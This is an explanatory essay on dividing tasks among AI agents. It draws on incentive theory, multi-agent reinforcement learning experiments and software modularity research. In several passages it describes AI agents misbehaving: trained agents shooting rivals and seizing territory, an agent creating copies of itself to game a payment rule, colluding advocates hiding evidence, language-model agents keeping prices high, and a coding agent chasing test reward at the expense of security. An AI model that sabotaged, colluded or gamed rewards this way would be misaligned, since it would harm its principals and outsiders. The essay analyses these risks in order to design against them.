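Economists have a reason to give each task one owner even where nobody would sabotage anyone. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studies teams whose members may do too little because they share the results. Suppose that outsiders can observe the team's output x but not any member's effort aᵢ. Effort costs agent i an amount vᵢ(aᵢ), and the agent receives a share sᵢ(x) of the output. The best effort for the team as a whole is the point where a little more would add as much to the cost as to the output:

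∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

But agent i stops where the extra cost equals the extra pay:

sᵢ′(x) · ∂x/∂aᵢ = vᵢ′(aᵢ).

Both equations can be true only if sᵢ′(x) = 1, meaning that agent i receives the whole value of any extra output. This would have to hold for all n agents at once, but if the team divides exactly what it produces, the shares of an extra unit add up to 1, not n. A team of two or more therefore can't reach the best effort. Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) prove this for sharing rules that jump suddenly as well. Since nobody knows who slacked, a penalty has to fall on everyone, and the penalties needed to deter every member add up to more than the lost output.

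The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose n agents share output equally, output is the sum of their efforts, and agent i's effort aᵢ costs it aᵢ²/2. Surplus (output minus the total cost of effort) is highest when each agent supplies one unit of effort, but each supplies only 1/n. A team of two then achieves 75% of the best possible surplus, and a team of ten achieves 19%. If someone could measure each agent's output and let the agent keep it, every agent would supply the full unit.

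Another remedy, from Holmstrom, is to let someone outside the team hold the money. With two agents, an owner could pay each of them 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Working costs an agent 0.5, so it gains 0.4 by working if it expects the other to work too. If it expects the other to slack, it does better to slack as well, because it would have to produce both units itself at a cost of 2.

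The remedy also depends on the agents being indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, finds that it can fail when they aren't, and considers a "massacre" contract that punishes every member but one when output is low. Because the money stays within the team, the spared agent collects what the others lose. This incentive would be risky for AI agents because one that could predict or influence who would be spared might profit from the team's failure.

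Agents free ride only if they have a reason to avoid effort. An AI agent doesn't get tired, but training could give it such a reason by rewarding it for finishing quickly or using little computation.

Once someone can measure work on each task, there is another reason not to share tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) prove in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that an employer in their model should never make two agents jointly responsible for a task. The agents divide their attention among many small tasks and earn a commission on each. Because the measurements are noisy, a commission exposes an agent to luck, and a risk-averse agent wants compensation for this. The risk in each commission costs ½rα²σ², where r is the agent's risk aversion, α is the commission rate, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error.

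For example, suppose there are two tasks, each needing one unit of attention, and each agent has one unit to give. Let r, α and σ² all equal 1. If the agents share both tasks, the employer needs four commissions, with a total risk cost of 2. Giving each agent one whole task gets the same work done with two commissions and a total risk cost of 1.

The model leaves out most reasons for putting two agents on one task, because it assumes that their attention adds up and that both know the same things. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can group tasks into jobs.

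They also recommend assigning tasks that are easy to measure and tasks that are hard to measure to different people. Critics of paying teachers by test scores worry that teachers will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture. If different teachers taught basic skills and higher-level thinking, the school could reward test scores in basic skills without drawing effort away from higher-level thinking. A coding agent that earns reward for passing tests might likewise neglect security, and the designer could make another agent responsible for it. But this works only if the jobs can be separated, and often the same lines of code determine both whether the tests pass and whether the program is secure.

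Restrictions can also replace rewards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis, an employer should limit a worker's other activities most strictly when the main work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission has a reason to return to selling, and so needs fewer restrictions than an official on a fixed wage. By the same reasoning, limiting an agent to its own files is most useful when nobody can score its work accurately.

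### Separate tasks with competing rewards

Giving agents separate subgoals doesn't help if they compete for rewards. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) considers workers paid according to their relative performance. Suppose two agents do unrelated jobs, and the one with the higher output gets a prize W while the other gets L. Agent 1 can improve its relative position by one unit either by producing one more unit or by destroying one unit of agent 2's output. Both actions raise its chance of winning by the same amount, and each is worth W − L times that amount. A larger gap between the prizes therefore encourages both effort and sabotage.

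Lazear concludes that some compression of wages is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory experiment, found that both effort and sabotage were higher when the gap between prizes was wider, as predicted. Participants committed less sabotage when the instructions used the word "sabotage". Communication between the employer and the workers could also reduce sabotage when they agreed on flat prizes and higher output.

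In this example the agents' jobs don't overlap, and only the ranking gives each a reason to harm the other. If each agent's reward depended only on its own output, neither would gain from sabotage. A designer who divides the work but ranks the agents against each other brings back the conflict that the division was meant to remove.

### When agents should help or oppose each other

Single ownership also removes any incentive to help. In *Incentives to Help in Multi-agent Situations*, Itoh (1991) models agents who each divide their effort between their own task and helping with the others'. The employer may prefer strict specialisation or teamwork. Itoh gives a condition under which teamwork is best and shows that the employer wants either no help or a substantial amount.

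A little help may not be worth arranging. An agent already working hard on its own task will start helping with another only if its share of that task's reward outweighs the extra effort. A smaller share exposes the agent to luck in the other task without producing any help. For AI agents, this suggests that a small team bonus on top of strong individual rewards may achieve little if helping takes a lot of effort. Helping can also take little effort, as when Shah and colleagues' robots only had to move out of each other's way.

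Sometimes the employer should make agents oppose each other. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes this argument for decisions that need evidence for both sides. According to *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011), Holmstrom and Milgrom would group tasks that are about equally easy to measure, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole would put conflicting tasks in separate jobs.

For example, an orchestrator might have to choose between moving a project to supplier A, moving it to supplier B, and leaving it where it is. Searching for evidence in favour of a supplier costs an agent 1 and succeeds half the time. The orchestrator chooses a supplier if evidence turns up for that supplier alone, and leaves the project where it is if evidence turns up for both or neither. It can reward agents based on the decision, but it can't see how hard they searched.

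Suppose one agent has both jobs and receives w if the project moves. After one search, the project moves with probability 1/2, so the agent expects w/2 − 1. After two searches, the probability is still 1/2, because evidence for both suppliers cancels out, so the agent expects w/2 − 2 and will never search twice, however large w is. Paying different amounts for the three decisions doesn't help. The agent would add a search for B only if the reward for choosing B exceeded the reward for choosing A by at least 4, and would add a search for A only if the reverse were true, so no set of rewards can meet both conditions.

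Now suppose each supplier has its own advocate, which receives w only if the orchestrator chooses that supplier. If both advocates search, each wins with probability 1/4 and has an expected payoff of w/4 − 1. An advocate that doesn't search gets nothing, so both will search if w is above 4.

The advocates have separate jobs but incompatible goals, and this conflict gives the orchestrator better information. A similar argument supports having one AI agent write code and another look for faults, since an agent rewarded when its code ships has little reason to find its own bugs. However, an advocate has a reason to hide evidence against its side, and the arrangement fails if the advocates collude. If they skipped one search and shared the reward, together they would expect to gain w/2 − 1 instead of w/2 − 2.

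### What a fixed division wastes

A designer who separates agents' resources has to decide how much each agent gets, usually before knowing how much it will need. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests an hour. Agent 1 needs 80 and agent 2 needs 20. If they share the server, it can serve all 100. With a fixed 50/50 split, agent 1 gets 50 and agent 2 uses only 20 of its 50, so the server handles 70 requests and leaves 30 of agent 1's unserved, even though it has the capacity for them.

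An 80/20 split would avoid the waste, but only if the designer knew which agent would need more. Suppose the needs are reversed half the time. The 80/20 split then serves 100 in some hours and 40 in others, which averages 70, the same as the even split. Every fixed split that gives each agent between 20 and 80 averages 70, so the designer can't recover the lost 30 without knowing the agents' current needs.

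The comparison changes when capacity is scarce. If each agent needs capacity for 80 requests, an even split serves 50 for each and uses the whole server. A shared pool also serves 100 in total, but each agent can gain at the other's expense by grabbing capacity early or exaggerating its needs. The split therefore wastes no capacity when it prevents this conflict, although it wastes the most when there is enough for both agents. A compromise would be to guarantee each agent 50 and lend out whatever it isn't using, provided that the agents can return borrowed capacity quickly.

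Dividing resources evenly can lose even more value when they are worth more together than separately. Suppose two agents share two graphics processors. Agent 1 is running a model that needs both, so the pair is worth 10 to it and one alone is worth 0. Agent 2 can use only one, which is worth 3 to it. Giving each agent one processor produces a total value of 3, while giving both to agent 1 produces 10.

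Giving both processors to agent 1 is also a partition, since each processor has exactly one user. The loss here comes from choosing the wrong partition. An orchestrator could choose the right one if it knew what the processors were worth to each agent, but both agents would have a reason to exaggerate if it asked them.

### Charging agents for the cost they impose

Economists have designed payments that remove this reason to exaggerate. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) considers an organisation whose head coordinates semi-autonomous subunits, and looks for pay rules that lead the subunits' managers to report accurate information and make the best decisions. An orchestrator with several subagents faces much the same problem.

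Let k be a possible allocation, vᵢ(k) its true value to agent i, and rᵢ(k) the value that agent i reports. The orchestrator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Under a Groves rule, it then pays agent i the sum of the other agents' reported values for that allocation, minus an amount hᵢ that agent i's report can't affect. Agent i's overall payoff is

vᵢ(k) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(k) − hᵢ.

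If agent i reports honestly, the orchestrator maximises exactly the first two terms. Agent i can't change hᵢ, so no other report can do better, whatever the other agents report.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule sets hᵢ equal to the highest total value that the others could have had if agent i were absent. The agent's net payment to the orchestrator is then

(others' best total without agent i) − (others' total in the chosen allocation).

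This is the externality that agent i's presence imposes on the other agents, measured by their reports. In the example, both processors go to agent 1. Without agent 1, agent 2 would have had 3, but now it has 0, so agent 1 pays 3 and has a net gain of 7. Without agent 2, agent 1 would still have had 10, so agent 2 pays nothing.

Lying doesn't help either agent. If agent 1 reports 20 instead of 10, it still pays 3, and if it reports 2, it loses the processors and its gain of 7. If agent 2 reports 12, it wins a processor but pays the 10 that agent 1 lost, for something worth only 3 to it.

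Under this rule, the agents still have separate jobs, but each agent's payoff, apart from hᵢ, is the total value to the group. An agent therefore gains by taking a resource only if the group gains too. Difference rewards in reinforcement learning work similarly, by rewarding each agent for what the team would lose without it.

A simpler version of the rule can decide who does a job. Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe the contract net, an early protocol in which a manager announces a task, contractors bid for it, and the winner may divide it further. Suppose three agents can do a job at costs of 18, 20 and 23. If the orchestrator pays the lowest bidder its own bid, the agent with the lowest cost has a reason to bid 19 and to spend effort guessing its rivals' bids. If the orchestrator pays the second-lowest bid, that agent receives 20 and can't do better than by bidding its true cost of 18.

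In the processor example, agent 1's payment of 3 can't simply go to agent 2, because agent 2 would then raise its report to 9 and collect 9. Zlotkin and Rosenschein object to the related Clarke tax because the money leaves the system and the agents lose its value. If the money is only a score that the orchestrator keeps, wasting it may not matter, but then the agents have to care about the score. An agent that wants only to finish its task and has no use for leftover money may as well bid its whole budget.

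Collusion is harder to deal with. Agents 1 and 2 could agree that agent 2 will report 0. Agent 1 would then get the processors for nothing and could give agent 2 part of the 3 it saved. The processors still go to the right agent, and the only loss is the orchestrator's revenue. The outcome is worse if agent 2 can register a copy of itself as a third agent. Suppose agent 2 and the copy each report 11 for one processor. Together they outbid agent 1, so each gets a processor. Removing either one would leave the others' total reported value at 11, so neither pays anything. The processors now produce a real value of 3 instead of 10. Software is easy to copy, so an orchestrator that uses such payments has to verify that its bidders really are separate.

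### Letting agents trade

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that people can resolve externalities by bargaining if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing. Suppose the designer gives each agent one processor but allows trade. Agent 2's processor is worth 3 to agent 2, and having it would raise agent 1's total from 0 to 10, so any price between 3 and 10 benefits both. At a price of 5, agent 1 gains 5 and agent 2 gains 2. Agent 1 ends up with both processors whichever agent owns them at the start, but initial ownership affects how the agents divide the gains.

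| Arrangement | Total value | Agent 1's net gain | Agent 2's net gain | Orchestrator receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One processor each, no trade | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| VCG, honest reports | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| VCG, agent 2 bids with a copy | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One processor each, then a sale at 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Trade can undo most of the damage from a bad partition, so a designer may not need to get the initial division right. But the total gain from the sale is only 7, so the agents won't trade if negotiating and moving the work cost more than that. They can also fail to agree when neither knows the other's valuation. If agent 2 believes its processor is worth 15 to agent 1 and holds out for 12, no sale takes place, although both would have accepted a price of 5. Unlike VCG, bargaining gives agents no general reason to report their values honestly.

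Agents also need the means to pay. *Decentralization and Collusion* (Baliga and Sjöström, 1998) studies agents who work on a project in sequence, share information that their employer doesn't have, and can collude. The Coase theorem, the formal version of the bargaining argument, doesn't apply to these agents because limited liability caps how much they can lose. How they divide the surplus then affects how well the project goes, so the employer has a reason to control the division. In the processor example, if agent 1 had a budget of 2, it couldn't buy the second processor, however valuable the processor was.

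Agents that can negotiate trades can also make agreements that harm outsiders. Bargaining lets agents find agreements that benefit all of them, and price-fixing among sellers is one such agreement. In experiments, language-model agents have kept prices high without being told to collude.

Neither method accounts for harm to anyone outside the transaction. Suppose agent 1's use of both processors exposes private data and does the public 8 worth of harm. The net value of that use is then 2, less than the 3 from letting agent 2 use one processor. The VCG rule would still give both processors to agent 1, and agent 2 would still be willing to sell. To prevent this, the designer would have to forbid the use or charge agent 1 for the 8, and both require someone to identify the harm beforehand.

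## Competition between agents trained by reinforcement learning

Incentive theory describes what an agent would gain from sabotage or restraint, but a real agent first has to learn how to do either. Reinforcement learning lets researchers observe what agents learn. An agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually favours the actions that led to more reward. Its policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Many methods learn a function Q(o, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a after observing o, with later rewards counting for less. The agent then usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When several agents learn at once, each agent's results depend on the others' changing policies. In the simplest setup, each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the others as part of its surroundings.

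### Fighting over apples

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes two grid games in which agents have separate rewards. In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and each apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent is rewarded only for the apples it collects, but either can take any apple. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to get apples that the other agent would have taken.

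Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removals were long, and less often if apples were plentiful or removals were short. They call the length of a removal the "conflict cost", but this cost falls on the agent that was hit, and the attacker gains more from a longer removal.

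A simple example shows why both changes matter. Suppose an agent can collect at most 0.2 apples a step and needs ten steps to aim and hit its rival. If 0.2 apples grow back each step, two peaceful agents get 0.1 each, so an attacker forgoes 1 apple during those ten steps. It then gains 2.5 apples if the rival is removed for 25 steps, but only 0.5 if the rival is removed for 5. If 0.4 apples grow back each step, both agents are already collecting as fast as they can, and an attack gains nothing.

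Leibo and colleagues also matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and recorded the payoffs. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas, in which each agent does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had.

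In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey receives a reward, with a bonus if both are that close. The wolves hunted together more often when the researchers increased this bonus or the reward distance.

Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues say this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. More capable agents may therefore fight more or less, depending on which behaviour the game rewards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that reinforcement learning made populations of AI agents more likely to overload a scarce resource.

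### Territory and exclusion

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the agents take. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) made regrowth depend on the number of apples left nearby. An empty spot has a 10% chance of regrowing an apple at each step if more than four apples remain within two squares, a 1% chance if one or two remain, and no chance if none do. An agent that strips an area keeps all the apples it takes, but everyone loses the future harvest. An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably.

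For about the first 900 training episodes, twelve agents learning together wandered at random and picked the apples they came across. The apples stayed plentiful, and the total harvest was close to its peak. Then the agents became so good at harvesting that they stripped the whole map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random.

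From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, because the agents had learned to shoot each other with a beam. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, which left fewer harvesters and gave the apples time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. More fighting led to a better joint result here, so a designer can't infer from a lack of fighting that the task is going well.

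In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. It learned to keep the others out of a small part of the map and harvest there without exhausting the apples. It collected more than the other eleven, which generally used up the apples in the much larger area left to them. Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and added walls to the map. Regions with a single entrance were the easiest to defend and led to the most unequal harvests. The first agent to learn to exclude the others could take most of the apples for a long time. On a map where one region was richer than the rest, the others never caught up.

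These results support the economic argument that a sole owner has a reason to look after a resource. But the owner in this experiment took its territory by force, and the other eleven agents still shared what was left. A designer might avoid both problems by assigning each agent a plot, provided the agents stay on their plots.

### Walls and shared rewards in later experiments

Researchers still use the commons game, often in a version called Commons Harvest. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes the same progression from exploration to depletion and conflict, then more sustainable harvesting. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, found that the outcome also depends on the number of agents. They added agents one at a time and let them keep learning. Harvests stayed good in all five training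 runs with two to four agents, but collapsed with five to seven. An agent keeps the whole apple it picks, but its share of the future loss shrinks as the number of agents grows.

The closest thing to a test of partition comes from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, who trained agents on three harvest maps. One map was open, and the other two divided the apples between two rooms, with either one or two entrances to each room. The researchers also varied how much of their rewards agents shared. At a sharing ratio of 0.25, for example, an agent gains a quarter as much from an apple that another agent picks as from one it picks itself. The mean returns were:

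| Sharing ratio | Open map | Rooms with one entrance | Rooms with two entrances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (own reward only) | 67 | 71 | 69 |
| 0.25 | 70 | 191 | 136 |
| 0.5 | 283 | 311 | 292 |
| 0.75 | 393 | 323 | 328 |
| 1 (common reward) | 420 | 338 | 342 |

When agents cared only about their own rewards, the walls made almost no difference. When they shared rewards a little, the agents in rooms did far better than those on the open map. With a common reward, the agents on the open map did best, so the walls may have become an obstacle once there was little conflict left to prevent. The maps may also differ in other ways, so comparisons between maps are less reliable than comparisons between levels of reward sharing on the same map.

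The rooms also limited the damage from a single selfish agent. Guo and colleagues placed selfish agents, trained on their own rewards, among agents trained on a common reward. On the open map, one selfish agent was enough to cause severe losses, because it tended to pick the last apple in a patch. With one-entrance rooms, severe losses required more than one, since a selfish agent that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second. This is a safety benefit, but the walls had entrances and nobody assigned agents to rooms, so the experiment shows the effect of a barrier, not of an enforced partition.

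In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model wrote a program for playing Gathering and revised it three times based on the results. Ten agents then ran the same program on a map with about 120 places where apples grow. In the best configuration, they collected 4.59 apples a step, compared with 0.77 for agents that learned by trial and error. One of the programs assigned each square to the agent that could reach it first, and the agents running it never fired.

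Avoiding fights explains only part of this gain. A hand-written program that sent every agent to the nearest apple and never fired collected 1.29 apples a step. Much of the remaining gain probably came from keeping agents from chasing the same apples, which helps the joint task even when nobody fights. However, all of Gallego's agents could see the whole map and count on the others to follow the same program. Assigning territories didn't always prevent fighting either. In another run, the model wrote a program that gave each agent a vertical strip of the map but also included rules for chasing and shooting the others.

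Other results are mixed. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), small language models trained on Commons Harvest learned some restraint, with about two agents harvesting while the rest waited. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), one group of agents with memory ended up fighting each other with beams, and doubling the training time barely changed the results of most other groups.

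Researchers directly varied scarcity, the number of agents and the sharing of rewards in these games, so the results are strong evidence about cause and effect within the games. They are weaker evidence about agents working on a codebase. Most of the agents in the games started with no knowledge, chose from a handful of moves, and couldn't negotiate or ask a person for help. They learned to shoot because, over thousands of episodes, firing at random sometimes increased their reward. A language model has already learned from its training text what sabotage is and that its users wouldn't want it.

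### Rewarding each agent for its own contribution

Guo and colleagues found that agents can do better by sharing part of their reward than by sharing all of it. In their Clean Up game, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a river. The mean return was 0 when agents kept their own rewards, 970 with a common reward, and 1,780 with a sharing ratio of 0.5. Shah and colleagues noted that a common reward goes even to idle agents. It also makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped.

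The difference reward keeps the common goal but makes each agent's effect on it easier to see. Let z be everything the agents do, and G(z) the team's score. Agent i receives

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z without i).

As under a Groves rule, agent i can't affect the subtracted term, so any change in its action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, call a system "factored" when its agents' goals agree with the team's in this way.

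For example, suppose that each of x agents using a server completes 10 − x jobs an hour, so the total is G = x(10 − x). An agent that stays off the server completes none. The designer could pay each agent for its own jobs or give it the difference reward, G(x) − G(x − 1):

| Agents on the server | Total jobs | Reward for own jobs | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
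| 6 | 24 | 4 | −1 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | −7 |

If each agent earns a reward for its own jobs, agents keep joining the server until nine are using it, and the total falls to 9. With the difference reward, the sixth agent would lose by joining, so five use the server and the total reaches its maximum of 25.

Rewarding every agent with the team's full score would give the same incentives, but they would be harder for agents to learn. Suppose there is a second server of the same kind. An agent joins the first server as its sixth user, which lowers that server's total from 25 to 24. At the same time, three agents join two others on the second server and raise its total from 16 to 25. The team's score rises by 8, so the agent, if rewarded with that score, may learn that joining helped. Its difference reward is −1, because the second server's total appears in both terms and cancels out.

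Wolpert and colleagues tested this with 168 agents that each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night was worth most to the group if six agents came. By week 2,000 of a typical run, the group's average reward was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 when every agent received the group's total, and 3.25 when the agents who came on a night split that night's value equally. Agents that received the group's total eventually reached the best result, but took more than thirty times as long as those with difference rewards. Equal shares led to the worst outcome, so separate rewards can work against the common goal even when they add up to the group's total.

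The best outcome for the group was not good for every agent. Six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 all crowded into the seventh. This doesn't matter if the agents are software and only the group's total counts, but it shows that a difference reward does not account for fairness.

Calculating G(z without i) can also be difficult. Wolpert and colleagues delete the agent's action from the record and recalculate the score, without asking what the other agents would have done if that agent had been absent. That works well in the bar problem, where agents affect each other only by crowding. In a codebase, deleting one agent's function would break all the code that calls it, even though the other agents might have written their code without the function if it had never existed. The difference reward could then greatly overstate the agent's contribution.

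Another option is to give agents different rewards and add a small reward for cooperating. Microsoft Research's *Decomposing tasks like humans* describes two agents that play Catch, a game in which the player moves a paddle under a falling ball. One agent sees the whole screen and suggests where to go. The other sees only a small area and controls the paddle. It earns a reward for catching the ball and a smaller one for following the suggestion. The pair learned to play perfectly three times as fast as a single agent. A reward of 0.1 for following suggestions worked every time, but with no such reward the paddle didn't arrive in time, and with a reward of 2.0 it tended to overshoot.

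### Learning the subgoals from a team reward

In Neary and colleagues' work on reward machines, a designer decides how to divide the task. Value decomposition tries to learn a division from the team's reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced a method, VDN, that estimates the team's expected reward as a sum:

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N).

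Each Qᵢ depends only on what agent i observes and does, so it works like a learned subgoal. After training, every agent picks the action that maximizes its Qᵢ, and together these actions maximize Q_tot. In the original experiments, this method worked much better than giving every agent the team's reward directly or controlling them all centrally.

A sum is more restrictive than it needs to be. *QMIX* (2018) allows any way of combining the Qᵢ in which raising one of them never lowers the total:

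∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

The agents can still choose separately, because the actions that maximize each Qᵢ together maximize Q_tot. This method can represent tasks that a sum can't, such as one that gives a reward of 1 if both agents do their part and 0 otherwise. But the ranking of each agent's actions must stay the same whatever the other agents do.

Many coupled tasks have no such order. Suppose agent 1 writes a file in a new or an old format, agent 2 writes a program to read it, and neither can see the other's choice. The new format is better, and a program for the new format can recover part of an old file. The team's payoffs are:

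| | Agent 2 reads new format | Agent 2 reads old format |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 writes new format** | 10 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 writes old format** | 4 | 8 |

No combination that QMIX allows can represent this table. Under QMIX, if Q₁ is at least as high for one format as for the other, writing that format must be at least as good whatever agent 2 does. But neither format is always at least as good, because writing the new format gives a reward of 0 instead of 8 when agent 2 reads the old one, and writing the old format gives 4 instead of 10 when agent 2 reads the new one.

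Agents trained with VDN would choose badly here. If they try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum ranks each agent's actions by their average reward. Agent 1 averages 5 with the new format and 6 with the old, so it writes the old format. Agent 2 averages 7 with the new format and 4 with the old, so it reads the new one. The team gets 4, although it would have received at least 8 by agreeing on either format. The agents share one reward and have no conflict, but each has learned a subgoal that doesn't account for the other's choice. The problem disappears if agent 2 can see which format agent 1 has chosen, or if the designer fixes the format in advance.

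Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in their games. VDN did better than individual rewards in several of them, including all three harvest maps, but poorly in harder games. They attribute the poor results to VDN's use of a sum, which can't capture complex interactions between agents.

### When divided training needs fewer examples

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask when several specialised language models learn a task from fewer examples than one model would. They split an answer into K consecutive segments and assign each to a different agent, which can read the question x and the earlier segments. If the subtasks are independent, the score for segment yᵢ depends only on that segment and the question:

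R = (1/K) Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ).

If they are dependent, the score also depends on the earlier segments:

R = (1/K) Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Let d be the number of adjustable parameters in the single model, dᵢ the number in agent i, and ε how far below the best possible expected reward a designer will accept. Leaving out logarithmic terms, Su and Wu prove that the following numbers of examples are enough, up to a constant factor:

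- one model: d/ε²
- independent subtasks: max(dᵢ)/ε²
- dependent subtasks: K²(d₁ + … + d_K)/ε²

Suppose four agents each have a quarter of the single model's parameters. If their subtasks are independent, the worst-case upper bound on the number of examples they need is a quarter of the single model's. If the subtasks are dependent, the bound is sixteen times the single model's, because errors in early segments can affect all the later ones. Dependent agents may need fewer examples than this.

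A designer might also treat dependent subtasks as independent and accept some error. Su and Wu measure this error by an alignment factor α, the largest difference between the divided reward and the true reward for any answer, so a higher α means worse alignment. The divided reward might be α too high for the answers the agents learn to give and α too low for the best answers, so even perfect training could leave the team 2α below the best result. The guarantee applies only if ε is greater than 2α, and the number of examples needed then grows with 1/(ε − 2α)² instead of 1/ε².

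For example, if the designer wants to get within 0.1 of the best reward and α is 0.03, the agents need 6.25 times as many examples as they would with perfect alignment. Four equal agents would lose their fourfold advantage over the single model, but seven would keep a slight one. If α were 0.05 or more, the theorem would give no guarantee however many examples the agents had.

Su and Wu first tested the theory on artificial data. In the independent version, each agent had to predict a number from its own inputs. In the dependent version, the number also included λ times the average of the earlier agents' numbers. Separate agents needed fewer examples than a single model when the subtasks were independent, but the single model did better when the subtasks were dependent. Both gaps widened as the number of agents grew. The separate agents did about as well as the single model when dependence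 was weak (λ = 0.1) and worse when it was strong (λ = 1).

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To create independent subtasks, they combined several unrelated questions. For dependent subtasks, they had one agent think about a problem and another solve it. The results showed the same pattern as those on the artificial data. The dependent split resembles the division into planning, writing and testing that Anthropic advises against, and the experiment somewhat supports that advice.

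These agents could not harm each other, so the results concern only how efficiently a team learns the joint task. The independent subtasks were also unusually easy to separate, since they were unrelated questions with no interface where errors could occur. Su and Wu leave partly dependent subtasks to future research, though these are probably the most common kind in software projects.

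## What studies of human software teams show about dividing work

Most large programs have parts that partly depend on each other, and people have been dividing the work on them for more than half a century. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways of dividing one small program. Both give each person a different job, but one makes the people who write the parts depend much more on each other.

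### Two ways to split one program

The program produces a keyword index. It reads lines of text and makes every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "clean the river" also gives "the river clean" and "river clean the". The program then prints all the shifts in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a line by any of its words.

The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines into memory, a second makes a table of the shifts, a third sorts the table, and a fourth prints the index. A small control module runs the others in turn. Small experiments suggested to Parnas that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way.

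In the second division, each module hides a design decision from the others, which Parnas calls information hiding. Only the line-storage module deals with how the text is stored in memory. Other modules get a character by calling a function with its line, word and character numbers. The shifting and sorting modules also provide functions, and no other module depends on whether they store their results or calculate them on demand.

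Both divisions work, and the finished programs could even be identical when they run. The difference appears when someone changes a design decision:

| Decision that changes | Modules affected if split by processing step | Modules affected if split by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | All | Line storage |
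| Making a table of the shifts instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, printing | Shifting |
| Sorting the whole list before printing | Sorting, printing | Sorting |

If five agents each owned one module of the first division, no two would edit the same code, but a change in how the program stores text would require all five to revise their modules. They would also have to design the shared tables together before any could start. In the second division, they would need to agree on little more than the functions' names and inputs, so they could work separately much sooner.

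For similar reasons, Anthropic advises against splitting a feature into planning, writing and testing, although these are stages of a project rather than steps in a program.

Information hiding differs from context isolation. Parnas wanted modules that would keep working if another module's internals changed. An agent can write code that doesn't rely on those internals even after reading them, and preventing it from seeing them may lead it to rely on a wrong guess about how they work.

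A designer also has to predict which decisions will change. Parnas recommends listing the difficult or changeable decisions first and giving each its own module. But he judged that his second division still revealed too much, because it fixed the order in which the shifting module lists the shifts. This ruled out a version that produces them in alphabetical order from the start.

### Communication and design rules

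Conway's *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) argued that organisations can produce only designs that copy their own communication structures. Bacchelli's university lecture *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems* illustrates this with a team of three that built a compiler with three steps and a team of five that built one with five.

Conway also argued that organising a team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work them out together can't communicate. An orchestrator rules out designs in the same way if it assigns files before it understands the task and doesn't let the agents exchange messages. The agents can then use a common data format only if the orchestrator specified one.

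The *Harvard Business Review* rejected Conway's paper because, as he recalls, its editors thought he hadn't proved his thesis. Fred Brooks later named the thesis Conway's law. Harvard researchers MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak tested a version of it by comparing programs from commercial firms with programs that do the same job but come from more loosely connected open-source communities. According to the website Softpanorama, they found strong evidence that products mirror the organisations that make them, and distributed teams tended to produce more modular software. But the comparison can't show whether loose organisation leads to modular software or whether only modular programs attract enough scattered volunteers.

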